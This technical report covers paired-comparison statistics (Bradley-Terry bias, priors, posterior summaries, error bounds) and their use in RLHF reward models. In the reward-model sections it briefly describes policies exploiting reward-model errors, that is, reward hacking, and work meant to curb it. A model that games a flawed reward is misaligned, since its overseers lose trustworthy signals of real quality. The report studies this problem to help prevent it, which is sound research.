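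When the estimate for one option is infinite, the estimates for others can still be usable. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, use chains of wins, such as A beat B and B beat C, to determine what the data imply about each pair. If chains run from A to C and from C to A, the fitted probability that A beats C lies strictly between 0 and 1. If chains run only from A to C, that probability is 1. If no chain runs in either direction, any probability fits equally well. Analysts can set aside the comparisons with fitted probabilities of 0 or 1 and estimate the rest as usual.

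Software doesn't always warn about an infinite estimate. Kosmidis and Firth fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the first 262 games of the 2014–15 NBA season, when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. A standard R routine gave the team a score of −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97 and no warning. The true estimate was minus infinity, but the routine had stopped at a finite value. Taken at face value, the standard error implies no clear evidence that the 76ers were worse than the Spurs, who had won 13 of 17.

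### Bias and how to reduce it

Finite estimates can also be wrong on average. Suppose A's true chance of beating B is 70%, which is a logistic gap of 0.85, and people compare them ten times. About 3% of the time, A wins all ten and the estimate is infinite. The average estimate is 0.90 if we exclude the cases where either option wins every comparison. It is too high because of the shape of the link. Near the top of the range, an extra win raises the estimated gap by more than an extra loss lowers it.

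The bias can go the other way if the analyst limits the scores to a fixed range, as many theoretical papers do. Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019), in *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated 25 options with true scores from −1 to 1 and five comparisons per pair, and restricted the estimates to the same range. On average, the estimates were too low for the best options and too high for the worst. An option whose true score is 1 can be underestimated but never overestimated, so its errors don't cancel. Allowing estimates from −2 to 2 removed much of the bias. They also prove that widening the range by any fixed amount improves the rate at which the bias shrinks as data accumulate, without worsening the rate for the mean squared error. Removing the limit makes the mean squared error infinite, because there is always some chance that an option wins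 every comparison.

Three other repairs add something to the log-likelihood that discourages extreme scores:

- **Firth's bias reduction** adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how much the comparisons reveal about the scores. When a score runs off to infinity, the determinant falls to zero and its logarithm to minus infinity, so the estimate stays finite. For one pair and the logistic link, this amounts to adding half a win to each side.
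- **A ridge penalty** subtracts λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, which is equivalent to a normal prior on the scores. The analyst has to choose λ.
- **Invented comparisons** are the subject of Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*. Pseudo-games give both options in every pair a small number of extra wins, δ. Alternatively, every option gets ρ wins and ρ losses against a phantom player whose score is fixed at zero.

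In the 70% example, the estimates from Firth's method average 0.85, including the cases where one side wins all ten, so almost all of the bias is gone. The next table shows the estimate each method gives for ten wins out of ten.

| Method | Estimated gap | P(A over B) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | 100% |
| Firth's bias reduction | 3.04 | 95% |
| Pseudo-games, δ = ½ | 3.04 | 95% |
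| Phantom player, ρ = 1 | 2.76 | 94% |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 2.13 | 89% |

Glickman suggests choosing δ by asking how likely A should be to win again, given one win and no other evidence. An answer of 75% corresponds to δ = ½, and 99% to δ = 1/98. The phantom player also fixes the zero point of the scores, which pseudo-games leave arbitrary. Under the logistic link, the phantom-player and ridge penalties have almost the same shape for scores near zero, but the ridge penalty grows much faster for large scores, so it shrinks an exceptional option's score more.

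Kosmidis and Firth prove that the same information penalty keeps the estimates finite for several other links, including the normal and the Cauchy. With those links, though, the penalty is no longer equivalent to Firth's bias reduction.

The gains in prediction can be large when data are scarce. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (Varin and Firth, 2024) used the early weeks of 28 English Premier League seasons to predict the remaining matches. Firth's method beat maximum likelihood in every season, whether fitted to 10 weeks of results or 30. A ridge penalty, with λ estimated from how consistently teams won or lost, usually did better still. After 10 or 15 weeks, maximum likelihood often did worse than a forecast based only on the long-run frequencies of home wins, draws and away wins. In simulations, the differences between the methods shrank as the data grew.

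Shrinkage can matter even with plenty of data. Glickman analysed all 2,430 regular-season games of Major League Baseball in 2025, where every maximum likelihood estimate was finite. The estimated gap between the best team, Milwaukee, and the worst, Colorado, was 1.365, which gives Milwaukee a 79.7% chance of beating Colorado. He then chose ρ = 40 by cross-validation, based on how well the model predicted held-out games. This added 80 imaginary games to each team's 162 real ones. The gap fell to 0.887 and Milwaukee's chance of winning to 70.8%, while the ranking stayed much the same.

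### When a neural network produces the scores

Reward models would be impossible to fit if each response's score were a separate parameter. Fang and colleagues list HH-RLHF, a public data set of judgments about helpful and harmless chatbot answers, as having 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 responses, so each response appears in one comparison on average. With separate parameters, one response in each pair would have won the only comparison, the estimated gap between the two scores would be infinite, and nothing would connect one pair to another. A neural network avoids this by computing every score from the text with one shared set of weights.

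With the logistic link, each comparison moves the weights in the direction that raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, by an amount proportional to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. In a typical reward model, the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of features of the response, so the likelihood equations carry over in a modified form. At a maximum, the total of each feature over the chosen responses equals its expected total under the model. If length were one of these features, for example, the expected total length would match the total length of the responses that annotators chose, whatever their reasons for choosing them.

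The log-likelihood is still concave in the scores, but usually not in the network's weights, because the scores are a nonlinear function of the weights. Training may therefore end at a point that isn't the global maximum. If only the last layer is trained, the problem is concave again.

Estimates can also become infinite when a network computes the scores. If the network is large enough to rank every training pair correctly, doubling the weights of its last layer doubles every gap between scores and makes every observed choice more probable. The likelihood then has no maximum, just as with the option that won ten out of ten. The same can happen in DPO, where the policy itself supplies the scores.

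Training usually stops well before the likelihood is maximised, so the size of the score gaps depends partly on when it stops. Suppose people always prefer the same item in a pair, and gradient ascent directly updates the pair's score gap under a logistic link, starting from zero with a step size of 1. The gap is about 4.6 after 100 steps and 6.9 after 1,000, and it grows by about 2.3 with each further tenfold increase in steps. The gaps in a real network can keep growing for the same reason, although the network is far more complicated. Larger gaps in effect weaken the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model.

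Stopping early therefore limits extreme scores much as a ridge penalty does. Developers who choose when to stop by log loss on held-out comparisons, rather than by accuracy, are tuning the amount of shrinkage, as Glickman did with ρ.

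## What does a Bayesian estimate add, and how much of it comes from the prior?

A Bayesian estimate adds a measure of uncertainty, and it can stay finite when an option has won every comparison. With plenty of data on every option, it nearly equals the maximum likelihood estimate. With little data the two can differ a lot, depending on the prior and on how the analyst summarises the posterior. Tests on language models give little evidence that a posterior by itself beats a well-trained point estimate. Most of the reported gains come from the prior, from other changes to the model, or from a penalty on uncertain answers.

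### The posterior and the usual priors

If g(s) is the prior density of the scores, the posterior under a link F is

p(s | data) ∝ g(s) × Π F(s_A − s_B)^(w_AB) F(s_B − s_A)^(w_BA),

where the product runs over the pairs that people compared and w_AB is the number of times A beat B. Taking logarithms gives the log-likelihood plus log g(s), apart from a constant. The highest point of the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate, is therefore a penalised maximum likelihood estimate with −log g(s) as the penalty. A normal prior with variance 1/λ on each score gives the ridge penalty with weight λ.

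Newman (2022), in *Ranking with multiple types of pairwise comparisons*, assumes that an option's chance of beating an average opponent, whose score is zero, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Changing variables from this probability to the option's score s gives the prior density F′(s). For the logistic link, this is a logistic prior with density F(s)(1 − F(s)), which is also the likelihood of one win and one loss against the average opponent. Newman's prior is therefore the same as Glickman's phantom player with ρ = 1. Under the normal link, the same assumption gives a standard normal prior.

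A third choice is a gamma prior on the strengths u = e^s, with density proportional to u^(a−1)e^(−bu). Fang and colleagues show that the MAP update is then Zermelo's update with a − 1 added to each option's wins and b added to the denominator. Changing b only rescales the strengths, whose unit is arbitrary. For two options, the prior on the win probability is uniform when a = 1 and concentrates around one half as a grows.

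Fang and colleagues also describe a 2017 comparison by Whelan, who judged priors for the Bradley-Terry model against four requirements, including that swapping all wins and losses should reverse the scores. The normal prior and the phantom-player prior met all four. The Dirichlet prior, which independent gamma strengths imply, failed at least one.

A prior that looks uninformative on one scale can be informative on another. Newman's prior is flat on each option's probability of beating an average opponent, but it gives a 37% chance that one of any two options beats the other more than 90% of the time, compared with 20% under a flat prior on that pair's win probability. With the logistic link, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 on each score implies a 75% chance that one of any two options wins more than 99% of their comparisons, though it may look even vaguer than Newman's.

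### Ten wins out of ten

Suppose A has beaten B in all ten of their comparisons. Maximum likelihood then estimates the probability p that A beats B as 1, which implies an infinite score gap. With a uniform prior on p, the posterior density is 11p^10, and the posterior probability that A is the better option is 99.95%. With a single pair, the posterior for p is the same under every link.

An analyst who reports a single estimate must choose a summary and a scale. The density 11p^10 is highest at p = 1, so the mode on the probability scale is the maximum likelihood estimate. Converting the density to the logistic score scale multiplies it by p(1 − p), the slope of the link. The new density is proportional to p^11(1 − p) and peaks at p = 11/12, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.40. The posterior mean of the gap is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93, which corresponds to p = 0.95. The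 table converts each summary back into a win probability.

| Scale | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Win probability, p | 1 | 0.917 |
| Odds, p/(1 − p) | 0.833 | 1 (infinite odds) |
| Logistic score gap | 0.917 | 0.949 |
| Normal score gap | 0.929 | 0.944 |

All eight figures come from the same prior and the same data. A MAP estimate therefore means little unless the analyst names the scale, as Newman points out when he chooses to maximise over scores rather than strengths. The link matters even for a single pair, because it defines the score scale. The posterior median corresponds to p = 0.939 on every scale. The equal-tailed 95% interval also converts directly, and runs from 0.715 to 0.998 for p, or from 0.92 to 6.07 for the logistic gap.

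The best summary of the posterior depends on its use. The mean of p, 11/12, is the right figure for predicting the next comparison, since it is the posterior probability that A wins again. If the average score difference is needed, for example as a reward, the right figure is the mean of the gap. Applying F to the mean gap doesn't give the mean of p, because F is curved.

In this example, ten straight wins are good evidence that A is better, but the estimated size of its lead depends largely on the prior. A prior equivalent to twenty earlier comparisons, split evenly, gives a mean of 0.67 for p and a mean gap of 0.72. A prior equivalent to only half a win and half a loss gives 0.95 and 4.27. A flat prior on the score gap itself doesn't give a valid posterior, because the likelihood approaches 1 as the gap grows, so the area under the likelihood curve is infinite.

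### How the link decides the computation

With many options, the posterior usually has no simple formula, so analysts approximate it or draw random samples from it. Their choice of method depends largely on the link function.

For the normal link, the standard sampler comes from Albert and Chib's *Bayesian Analysis of Binary and Polychotomous Response Data* (1993). It fills in the unobserved difference between the two impressions that Thurstone imagined in each comparison. In the example, a uniform prior on p corresponds to a standard normal prior on the gap t. The sampler starts from any value of t and draws ten differences from a normal distribution with mean t and variance 1, keeping only positive values because A won every time. It then draws a new t from a normal distribution with mean equal to the sum of those differences divided by 11 and variance 1/11. Repeating these two steps many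 times gives draws from the posterior, with an average t of about 1.59. With many options, the second step is an ordinary Bayesian linear regression.

For the logistic link, Caron and Doucet (2012) build a sampler from the race between exponential waiting times that leads to Bradley-Terry. If the options' strengths u_A and u_B are the rates of their waiting times, the winner's time has rate u_A + u_B. For each pair, the sampler draws Z, the total of the winners' times over n_AB comparisons, from a gamma distribution with shape n_AB and rate u_A + u_B. Given these totals and a gamma prior with shape a and rate b, each option's strength has a gamma distribution whose shape is a plus its number of wins and whose rate is b plus the totals for all its pairs. Both steps are easy to compute, but the method relies on gamma priors.

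Normal priors require a different method, which Polson, Scott and Windle introduced in *Bayesian Inference for Logistic Models Using Pólya–Gamma Latent Variables* (2013). They add a positive random weight ω for each pair. Given ω, the pair's results act like a single normal measurement of the score gap, with value (w_AB − n_AB/2)/ω and variance 1/ω. The scores can then be drawn as in a linear regression, as in Albert and Chib's method.

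Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a general sampler that uses the slope of the log posterior, works with any smooth link. But the posterior can have several peaks with the Cauchy link, and the sampler may stay near one of them.

The Laplace approximation takes less computation. It replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the MAP estimate, whose variance is the inverse of the curvature there. In the ten-win example with the logistic link, it gives a mean gap of 2.40 and a standard deviation of 1.04, compared with exact values of 2.93 and 1.32. The upper end of its 95% interval is 4.4 instead of 6.1, because a normal distribution misses the long tail towards very large gaps. The approximation is more accurate when the results are less one-sided, and it is the usual choice for neural networks because it needs only one trained model.

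In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2005), Chu and Ghahramani combined the Laplace approximation with the normal link. They treat the score as an unknown function f of an option's features. A Gaussian process prior makes the scores of any set of options jointly normal, and the scores of options with similar features are more highly correlated. Comparing two options therefore shifts the estimated scores of similar ones, including options that nobody has compared. The prior includes the rate at which the correlation falls with the distance between features, which they choose by maximising the probability of the observed comparisons.

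The normal link makes prediction easy in this model. If the gap between two options has posterior mean m and variance v, in units where the judgment noise has variance 1, the probability that the first wins is Φ(m/√(1 + v)). For m = 2, this probability falls from 98% with no uncertainty to 81% with v = 4. Averaging over a normal posterior pulls predictions towards 50% but never changes the predicted winner. This holds for every link in this report, because they are all symmetric.

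### When the two estimators agree

The next table uses the logistic link and a uniform prior on p.

| A's wins | Maximum likelihood gap | Posterior mean gap | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| 700 of 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| 99 of 100 | 4.60 | 4.18 | 0.81 |

In the first three rows, ten times as much data cuts the difference between the estimates by a factor of about ten but the standard deviation by a factor of only about three, so the prior's effect soon becomes small relative to the total uncertainty. The prior can still matter with many comparisons if the results are lopsided. In the last row, the two estimates are 0.42 apart after a hundred comparisons with a single upset.

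By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate as comparisons accumulate, provided that the model is correct, the number of scores is fixed, the comparisons connect all the options, and the prior doesn't rule out the true scores. The variance of this distribution is the inverse of the total information, to which each comparison contributes F′(t)²/(F(t)(1 − F(t))), where t is the true gap between the two scores. The theorem doesn't cover cases where the number of options grows with the data and each appears in only a few comparisons, or neural networks with more weights than training examples. In those cases, the prior can keep its influence however large the data set becomes.

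Analysts comparing many options can estimate the prior from the data, a method called empirical Bayes. Suppose the maximum likelihood scores of a hundred players have a variance of 1.00, and each score has a standard error of 0.6. Estimation error accounts for about 0.36 of that variance, so the true scores have a variance of roughly 0.64. With a normal prior, each estimate then shrinks to 64% of its original distance from the mean.

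In *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, Gu and Koenker (2021) estimate the whole shape of the prior, not just its variance. They simulated 100 players and measured how well several methods recovered the true ranking. With 1,000 pairings in total, the estimates were too noisy for shrinkage to help much, and with 100,000, maximum likelihood was already accurate. Shrinkage helped most between these extremes, but the benefit was modest when players of similar ability met, and there was almost no difference between the methods when pairings were random.

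Gu and Koenker also ranked 86 journals by treating citations as comparisons. Among the top ten, the empirical Bayes ranking differed from maximum likelihood only in swapping third and fourth place. They explain that shrinkage would preserve the order if all the scores had the same standard error. It can move one option past another only when their scores have different standard errors.

### Using the uncertainty of a reward model

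Averaging over a normal posterior never changes the predicted winner, so a Bayesian reward model must use its uncertainty in some other way to choose different responses. The usual proposal is to lower the reward of responses the model is uncertain about, because a policy that searches for high scores tends to find responses that the model overrates, and these are often unlike anything in the model's training data.

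This penalty doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. The usual training objective is linear in the reward, so its expected value depends on the posterior mean and not on the variance. In that objective, β weights the divergence from the reference model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives two alternatives for a normal posterior with mean μ and variance σ². The first treats e^(r/β) as the likelihood that an answer with reward r is optimal. Averaging this over the posterior gives an effective reward of μ + σ²/(2β), which raises the reward of uncertain answers. In the second, an adversary picks the reward distribution but is penalised for departing from the posterior, which gives μ − σ²/(2β).

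If μ = 1, σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the same answer is worth 1, 2 or 0 depending on the rule. The reason to use the penalty is therefore to guard against errors in the reward model. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show which rule works best.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of the penalty in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They fine-tuned a 70-million-parameter reward model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network fixed. A Laplace approximation over those weights gave each score a variance. A much larger reward model, trained on human judgments, labelled the training pairs and judged the results in place of people. For each of 1,000 prompts, a language model wrote 12,500 responses, and the small model picked the best of n.

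As n grew, the responses picked by the plain MAP model first improved and then got worse. Subtracting a multiple of the posterior standard deviation or variance from the score considerably reduced this decline, and the penalised version beat the point estimate. The whole gain came from the penalty. The Laplace posterior, which approximates the full Bayesian posterior, is centred on the MAP score, so without the penalty it would have picked the same responses.

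Many later reward models apply the Laplace approximation only to the last layer, which computes the score as θ·z from the features z of a response. *RewardUQ* (2026) gives the standard deviation of the score as √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where

H = Σ F′(gap)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses, and λ comes from a normal prior on θ. Under the logistic link, F′ is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.0099 for a pair in which one response has a 99% chance of being chosen, so the even pair gets 25 times the weight. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work and leaves out these weights to save computation. Its uncertainty estimates then treat both kinds of pair as equally informative, and the shape of the link no longer affects H.

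The prior matters most for responses with features in a direction that no comparison has tested. Only λI remains in H for that direction, so the standard deviation is the size of those features divided by √λ. This value depends on the prior but not on any human judgment. The penalty is meant to catch unusual responses like these.

*RewardUQ* compares this Bayesian last layer with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to produce varying scores. The study used three training sets of roughly 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and measured the models' accuracy and whether their confidence was justified. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but an ensemble of small networks beat it on one training set. Starting from a model already tuned for scoring answers mattered more than the choice of method. The study didn't train any policies.

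A posterior can also guide data collection. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies the Laplace approximation to a reward head of about 512 parameters and uses the resulting uncertainty to choose which comparisons to ask people to make.

### Variational reward models

Two models from 2026 use variational inference, which trains a network to output a simple distribution close to the posterior. A Laplace approximation is instead computed from a model that is already trained.

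Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a reward model that takes N example comparisons as input before it scores a new pair, so a user can change the standard of judgment without retraining. For each pair, the model outputs a Beta distribution over the win probability, whose mean is the usual Bradley-Terry probability. The training objective rewards predicting the human choice and penalises the Beta distribution's distance from a uniform prior, with weight λ(N).

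If the model could fit each pair freely, the best mean after one win would be (1 + 1/λ(N))/(2 + 1/λ(N)), so the confidence drawn from a single human choice depends on the weight λ(N) that the developer chooses. With λ(N) = 1, the mean is 2/3, the ordinary posterior mean. With λ(N) = 0.1, it is 11/12, as if the annotator had chosen the same answer ten times.

With 64 examples, the model scored 70.8% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, against 70.2% for a standard Bradley-Terry model. Its results varied by about one point between runs, so the 0.6-point difference isn't clear evidence of an improvement, and with fewer examples it scored lower. It did better at following mixed preferences. When some of the 32 examples had their labels reversed, its choices missed the intended mixture by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model trained to read examples in the same way. Removing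 the prior term raised the error to 0.25, so nearly all of this gain came from the prior.

Hong and colleagues also trained policies on mathematics problems. On a 500-problem test, the policy trained with their model solved 53.8% and the one trained with a Bradley-Terry reward solved 51.4%, a difference of 12 problems. Raising the prior weight from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the result with their model to 50.2%. The reward in this experiment was a score multiplied by a confidence term, which they describe as a heuristic, so the experiment doesn't test the posterior mean.

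Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) proposed the other variational model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. It computes the score from non-negative factors, with gamma priors that push most of them towards zero. This is meant to stop the model from relying on superficial features such as length. The table shows the percentage of held-out human choices that each model predicted correctly.

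| Base model and training data | Bradley-Terry | Ensemble | Variational model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs | 68.8 | 69.9 | 74.2 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs | 72.1 | 72.8 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 pairs | 74.5 | 75.1 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 pairs | 76.6 | 76.9 | 78.8 |

This is the clearest case of a Bayesian reward model beating a point estimate on accuracy. The gain barely shrinks with ten times the data, although a prior's influence normally fades as data accumulates. This may be because the prior on the factors applies separately to each response, so adding responses doesn't outweigh it. It may also be because restricting the factors to non-negative values helps by itself. The experiment changed the prior, the posterior and the form of the score together, so it can't separate their effects.

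The evidence from trained policies is weaker. Duan and colleagues used their reward model to train two language models and report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the untrained versions on eight benchmarks. Averaging the individual benchmark scores in the same table gives gains of about 7.5 and 0.2 points. About two-thirds of the larger gain comes from a single trivia test. For the second model, four of the five policies trained with competing reward models have a higher average than the policy trained with theirs.

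### Uncertainty penalties without a posterior

Other work estimates uncertainty without a prior or a posterior, most commonly with an ensemble of reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The spread in their scores measures how much the scores depend on randomness in training, which isn't the same as a posterior variance. This measure is also noisy when the ensemble is small. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of a variance estimated from five models at about 71%.

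Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with identical data and settings, and found that their scores for the same answer varied widely. They then trained policies to stay closer to the reference model wherever the reward was uncertain. In a toy problem with three possible answers and known variances, this cut the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%. With language models, they trained 80 policies with each method, and the main reported benefit was less variation between policies, which makes training more dependable but doesn't show that the average reward is higher.

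Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a simpler signal. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and treat a large prediction error as a sign that a response is unusual. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, picking the best of 512 responses by reward alone gave 71.5% correct answers. Subtracting the prediction error from the reward raised this to 81.1%, so a penalty can improve on a point estimate without Bayesian inference.

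The error signal alone scored 80.3% on the same problems. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks far from the network's training data, the reward alone gave 1.7%, the combination 11.0% and the error signal alone 22.1%. In that test, most of the benefit came from avoiding unusual responses, and adding the reward model's scores made the choice of response worse.

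## How does the shape of the link enter the error guarantees?

Error guarantees are weaker when the link F is flatter. Where F is nearly flat, a large change in the gap between two scores hardly changes how often each option wins, so comparisons contain little information about the size of the gap. Most error bounds therefore include the slope of the link at the largest gap the analyst allows, and under the logistic link these bounds grow exponentially with the range of the scores. Some recent algorithms avoid that growth by asking people to compare options of similar quality. All the results below assume that the analyst knows the true link.

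### Why lopsided pairs reveal little about a gap

Under the logistic link, one comparison contributes F′(t) to the information about a true gap t. After n comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is therefore about 1/√(nF′(t)). The table shows how many comparisons are needed to reduce the standard error to 0.5.

| True gap | Favourite wins | 1/F′ | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
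| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 38 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 57 | 226 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2,983 | 12,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 | 88,000 |

At a gap of 10 the favourite loses about once in 22,000 comparisons, and at a gap of 11 about once in 60,000. It would win all of 1,000 comparisons with probability 96% at a gap of 10 and 98% at a gap of 11. At gaps this large, a few comparisons are enough to identify the better option, but estimating the size of the gap takes a great many.

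Each link has its own unit for the gap between two items, so a fair comparison of links has to fix the win probability and express the standard error as a share of the gap. When the favourite wins 99% of the time, reducing the standard error to 10% of the gap takes roughly 260 comparisons under the normal link, 480 under the logistic and 9,900 under the Cauchy.

### The theorem of Shah and colleagues

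The bounds that much later work builds on come from Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. They consider d options and n comparisons that the analyst chooses in advance, with P(A chosen over B) = F((s_A − s_B)/σ). For the maximum likelihood estimate, they prove that

expected average squared error of the compared gaps ≤ c (ζ²/γ²) σ² d/n,

expected total squared error of the scores ≤ c (ζ²/γ²) σ² d/(λ₂n).

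Here c is an unspecified constant that may differ between the two lines. The other terms are:

- **σ**, the scale of the noise, which the analyst has to know.
- **B**, a limit on the scores, which lie between −B and B and sum to zero. It doesn't appear in the formulas directly, but it sets the largest possible gap, 2B, and so determines γ and ζ. Some limit is necessary, because the worst-case error of any estimator becomes infinite as B grows.
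- **γ**, the smallest curvature of −log F for values between −2B/σ and 2B/σ.
- **ζ**, the steepest slope of F in that range, divided by F(1 − F) at its edge. It limits how far a single surprising answer can pull the estimate.
- **λ₂**, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian of the comparison graph. The Laplacian L is a matrix that records how often people compared each pair. If e is the list of errors in the scores, eᵀLe is the average of (e_A − e_B)² over all the comparisons.

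The ratio ζ²/γ² comes from bounding how far the log-likelihood's peak can be from the true scores. Noise gives the log-likelihood a small slope at the true scores, and ζ limits that slope. The log-likelihood's curvature is at least γ, so its peak can't be further from the true scores than roughly the slope divided by γ. Squaring this distance gives the ratio. The 2015 preprint of the same title by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues has ζ/γ in its bounds on expected error, but the squared ratio in the journal version is what follows from this argument.

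The next table gives the constants for σ = 1. In the "rescaled" rows, the normal link is Φ(t/1.7), to match the logistic.

| Link | Largest gap | γ | ζ | ζ²/γ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2 | 0.105 | 2.38 | 514 |
| Logistic | 4 | 0.018 | 14.2 | 640,000 |
| Normal | 2 | 0.114 | 17.9 | 25,000 |
| Normal | 4 | 0.0005 | 12,600 | 5.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Normal, rescaled | 2 | 0.110 | 2.23 | 409 |
| Normal, rescaled | 4 | 0.021 | 25.4 | 1,500,000 |

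The normal link has a larger unit than the logistic, so a gap of 4 means the favourite wins 99.997% of the time under the normal link and 98.2% under the logistic. Without rescaling, the normal link's constants look much worse at that gap only because of this difference in units. After rescaling, the two links have similar constants. For the case in the first row, the journal version gives γ = 0.25 and ζ = 1.43, which don't match its definitions. The 0.25 is the curvature at a gap of zero.

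These constants greatly overstate the difficulty. ζ combines the link's slope at the centre with F(1 − F) at the edge, although no single gap has both values. Under the logistic link, the pull of one answer is the actual result minus the predicted probability, which is never more than 1 in size. Replacing ζ with 1 reduces the constant for a largest gap of 4 from 640,000 to about 3,200. Large-sample theory gives a constant of at most 57, even if every compared pair has a gap of 4.

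Shah and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every estimator, proportional to σ²d/(ζn). It matches the upper bound in d and n, so no method can improve on maximum likelihood by more than a factor that is constant in d and n. That factor depends on the link, and the theorem constrains it only loosely. Apart from unspecified constants, the two bounds differ by a factor of ζ³/γ², which under the logistic link is about 1,200 for a largest gap of 2 and 9 million for a largest gap of 4.

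The theorem also requires γ to be positive, which rules out some links. For the Laplace link, −log F is a straight line at negative gaps, so γ is zero for every B. The Cauchy link meets this condition only if no favourite wins more than about 63% of the time. The restriction is a limitation of the proof, since comparisons carry information about the scores under both links.

### Which pairs people compare

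The eigenvalue λ₂ measures how well the comparisons connect the options, and it is zero if the options split into groups with no comparisons between them. Suppose an analyst divides comparisons of ten options evenly among the chosen pairs. Then λ₂ is 0.22 if people compare every pair, 0.11 if they compare one central option with each of the others, and 0.011 if they compare only neighbours in a chain. The error bound for the chain is therefore 20 times the bound for all pairs.

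The real difference is probably smaller. Shah and colleagues also study a case where people report each gap as a number, with normal noise. The error is then proportional to the sum of 1/λ over the nonzero eigenvalues of L. This sum is 41 for all pairs, 73 for the central option and 149 for the chain. They conjectured that the same sum determines the error for comparisons. Lee and Courtade later proved one direction of the conjecture, with improved lower bounds, in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*.

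A sparse, well-connected comparison graph called an expander gives the same error as comparing every pair, up to a constant factor. There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000 options, but in an expander each option needs only a few comparison partners. Shah and colleagues recommend such graphs when data are limited.

### When a good estimate gives a bad policy

A small average error over the compared pairs isn't enough for training a policy, because the policy may choose responses that people rarely or never compared. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies this problem for rewards of the form θ·z, where z is a fixed list of d features of a response. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a neural network.

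In place of the Laplacian they use Σ, the average of (z_A − z_B)(z_A − z_B)ᵀ over the comparisons. The two matrices are identical if every option has a feature of its own. Apart from a small regularisation term, their bound for the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ is

√((θ̂ − θ)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ)) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)),

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The left side is the root-mean-square error of the compared gaps, and γ is the slope of the logistic link at the largest possible gap. If no feature vector is longer than M and θ is no longer than B, that gap is 2MB. The paper's lemma gives the slope at MB, but its proof uses 2MB.

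The estimate therefore converges for the compared pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that the policy can still fail, using an example with four responses and θ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3. The n − 1 comparisons determine the second weight, 0.1, very precisely. The estimate of the first weight depends on the single comparison, which response 2 wins 27% of the time although it is worse than response 3. When response 2 wins, the estimated first weight is positive, and a greedy policy, which always picks the response with the highest estimated reward, picks response 1 or 2. Both are at least 1.0 worse than response 4.

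More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 can't correct this mistake, so the average loss stays near 0.27 however large n becomes. Zhu and colleagues prove that this loss is at least 0.1 for n above 500. The average error over the compared pairs still shrinks to zero, because the misleading comparison is only one of n.

Their remedy is a pessimistic policy, which subtracts a penalty from each estimated reward before choosing. For a response with features z, the penalty is

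f √((z − v)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − v)),

where f is the error bound above and v is a reference vector. The reference is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The penalty is large if few comparisons bear on the difference between z and v, much as in the Bayesian reward models that penalise uncertain answers.

In the example, Zhu and colleagues set v = 0, which matches the features of response 3. The penalty for response 4 then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the penalties for responses 1 and 2 stay large. With enough data, the pessimistic policy chooses response 4. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero, while the greedy policy's did not.

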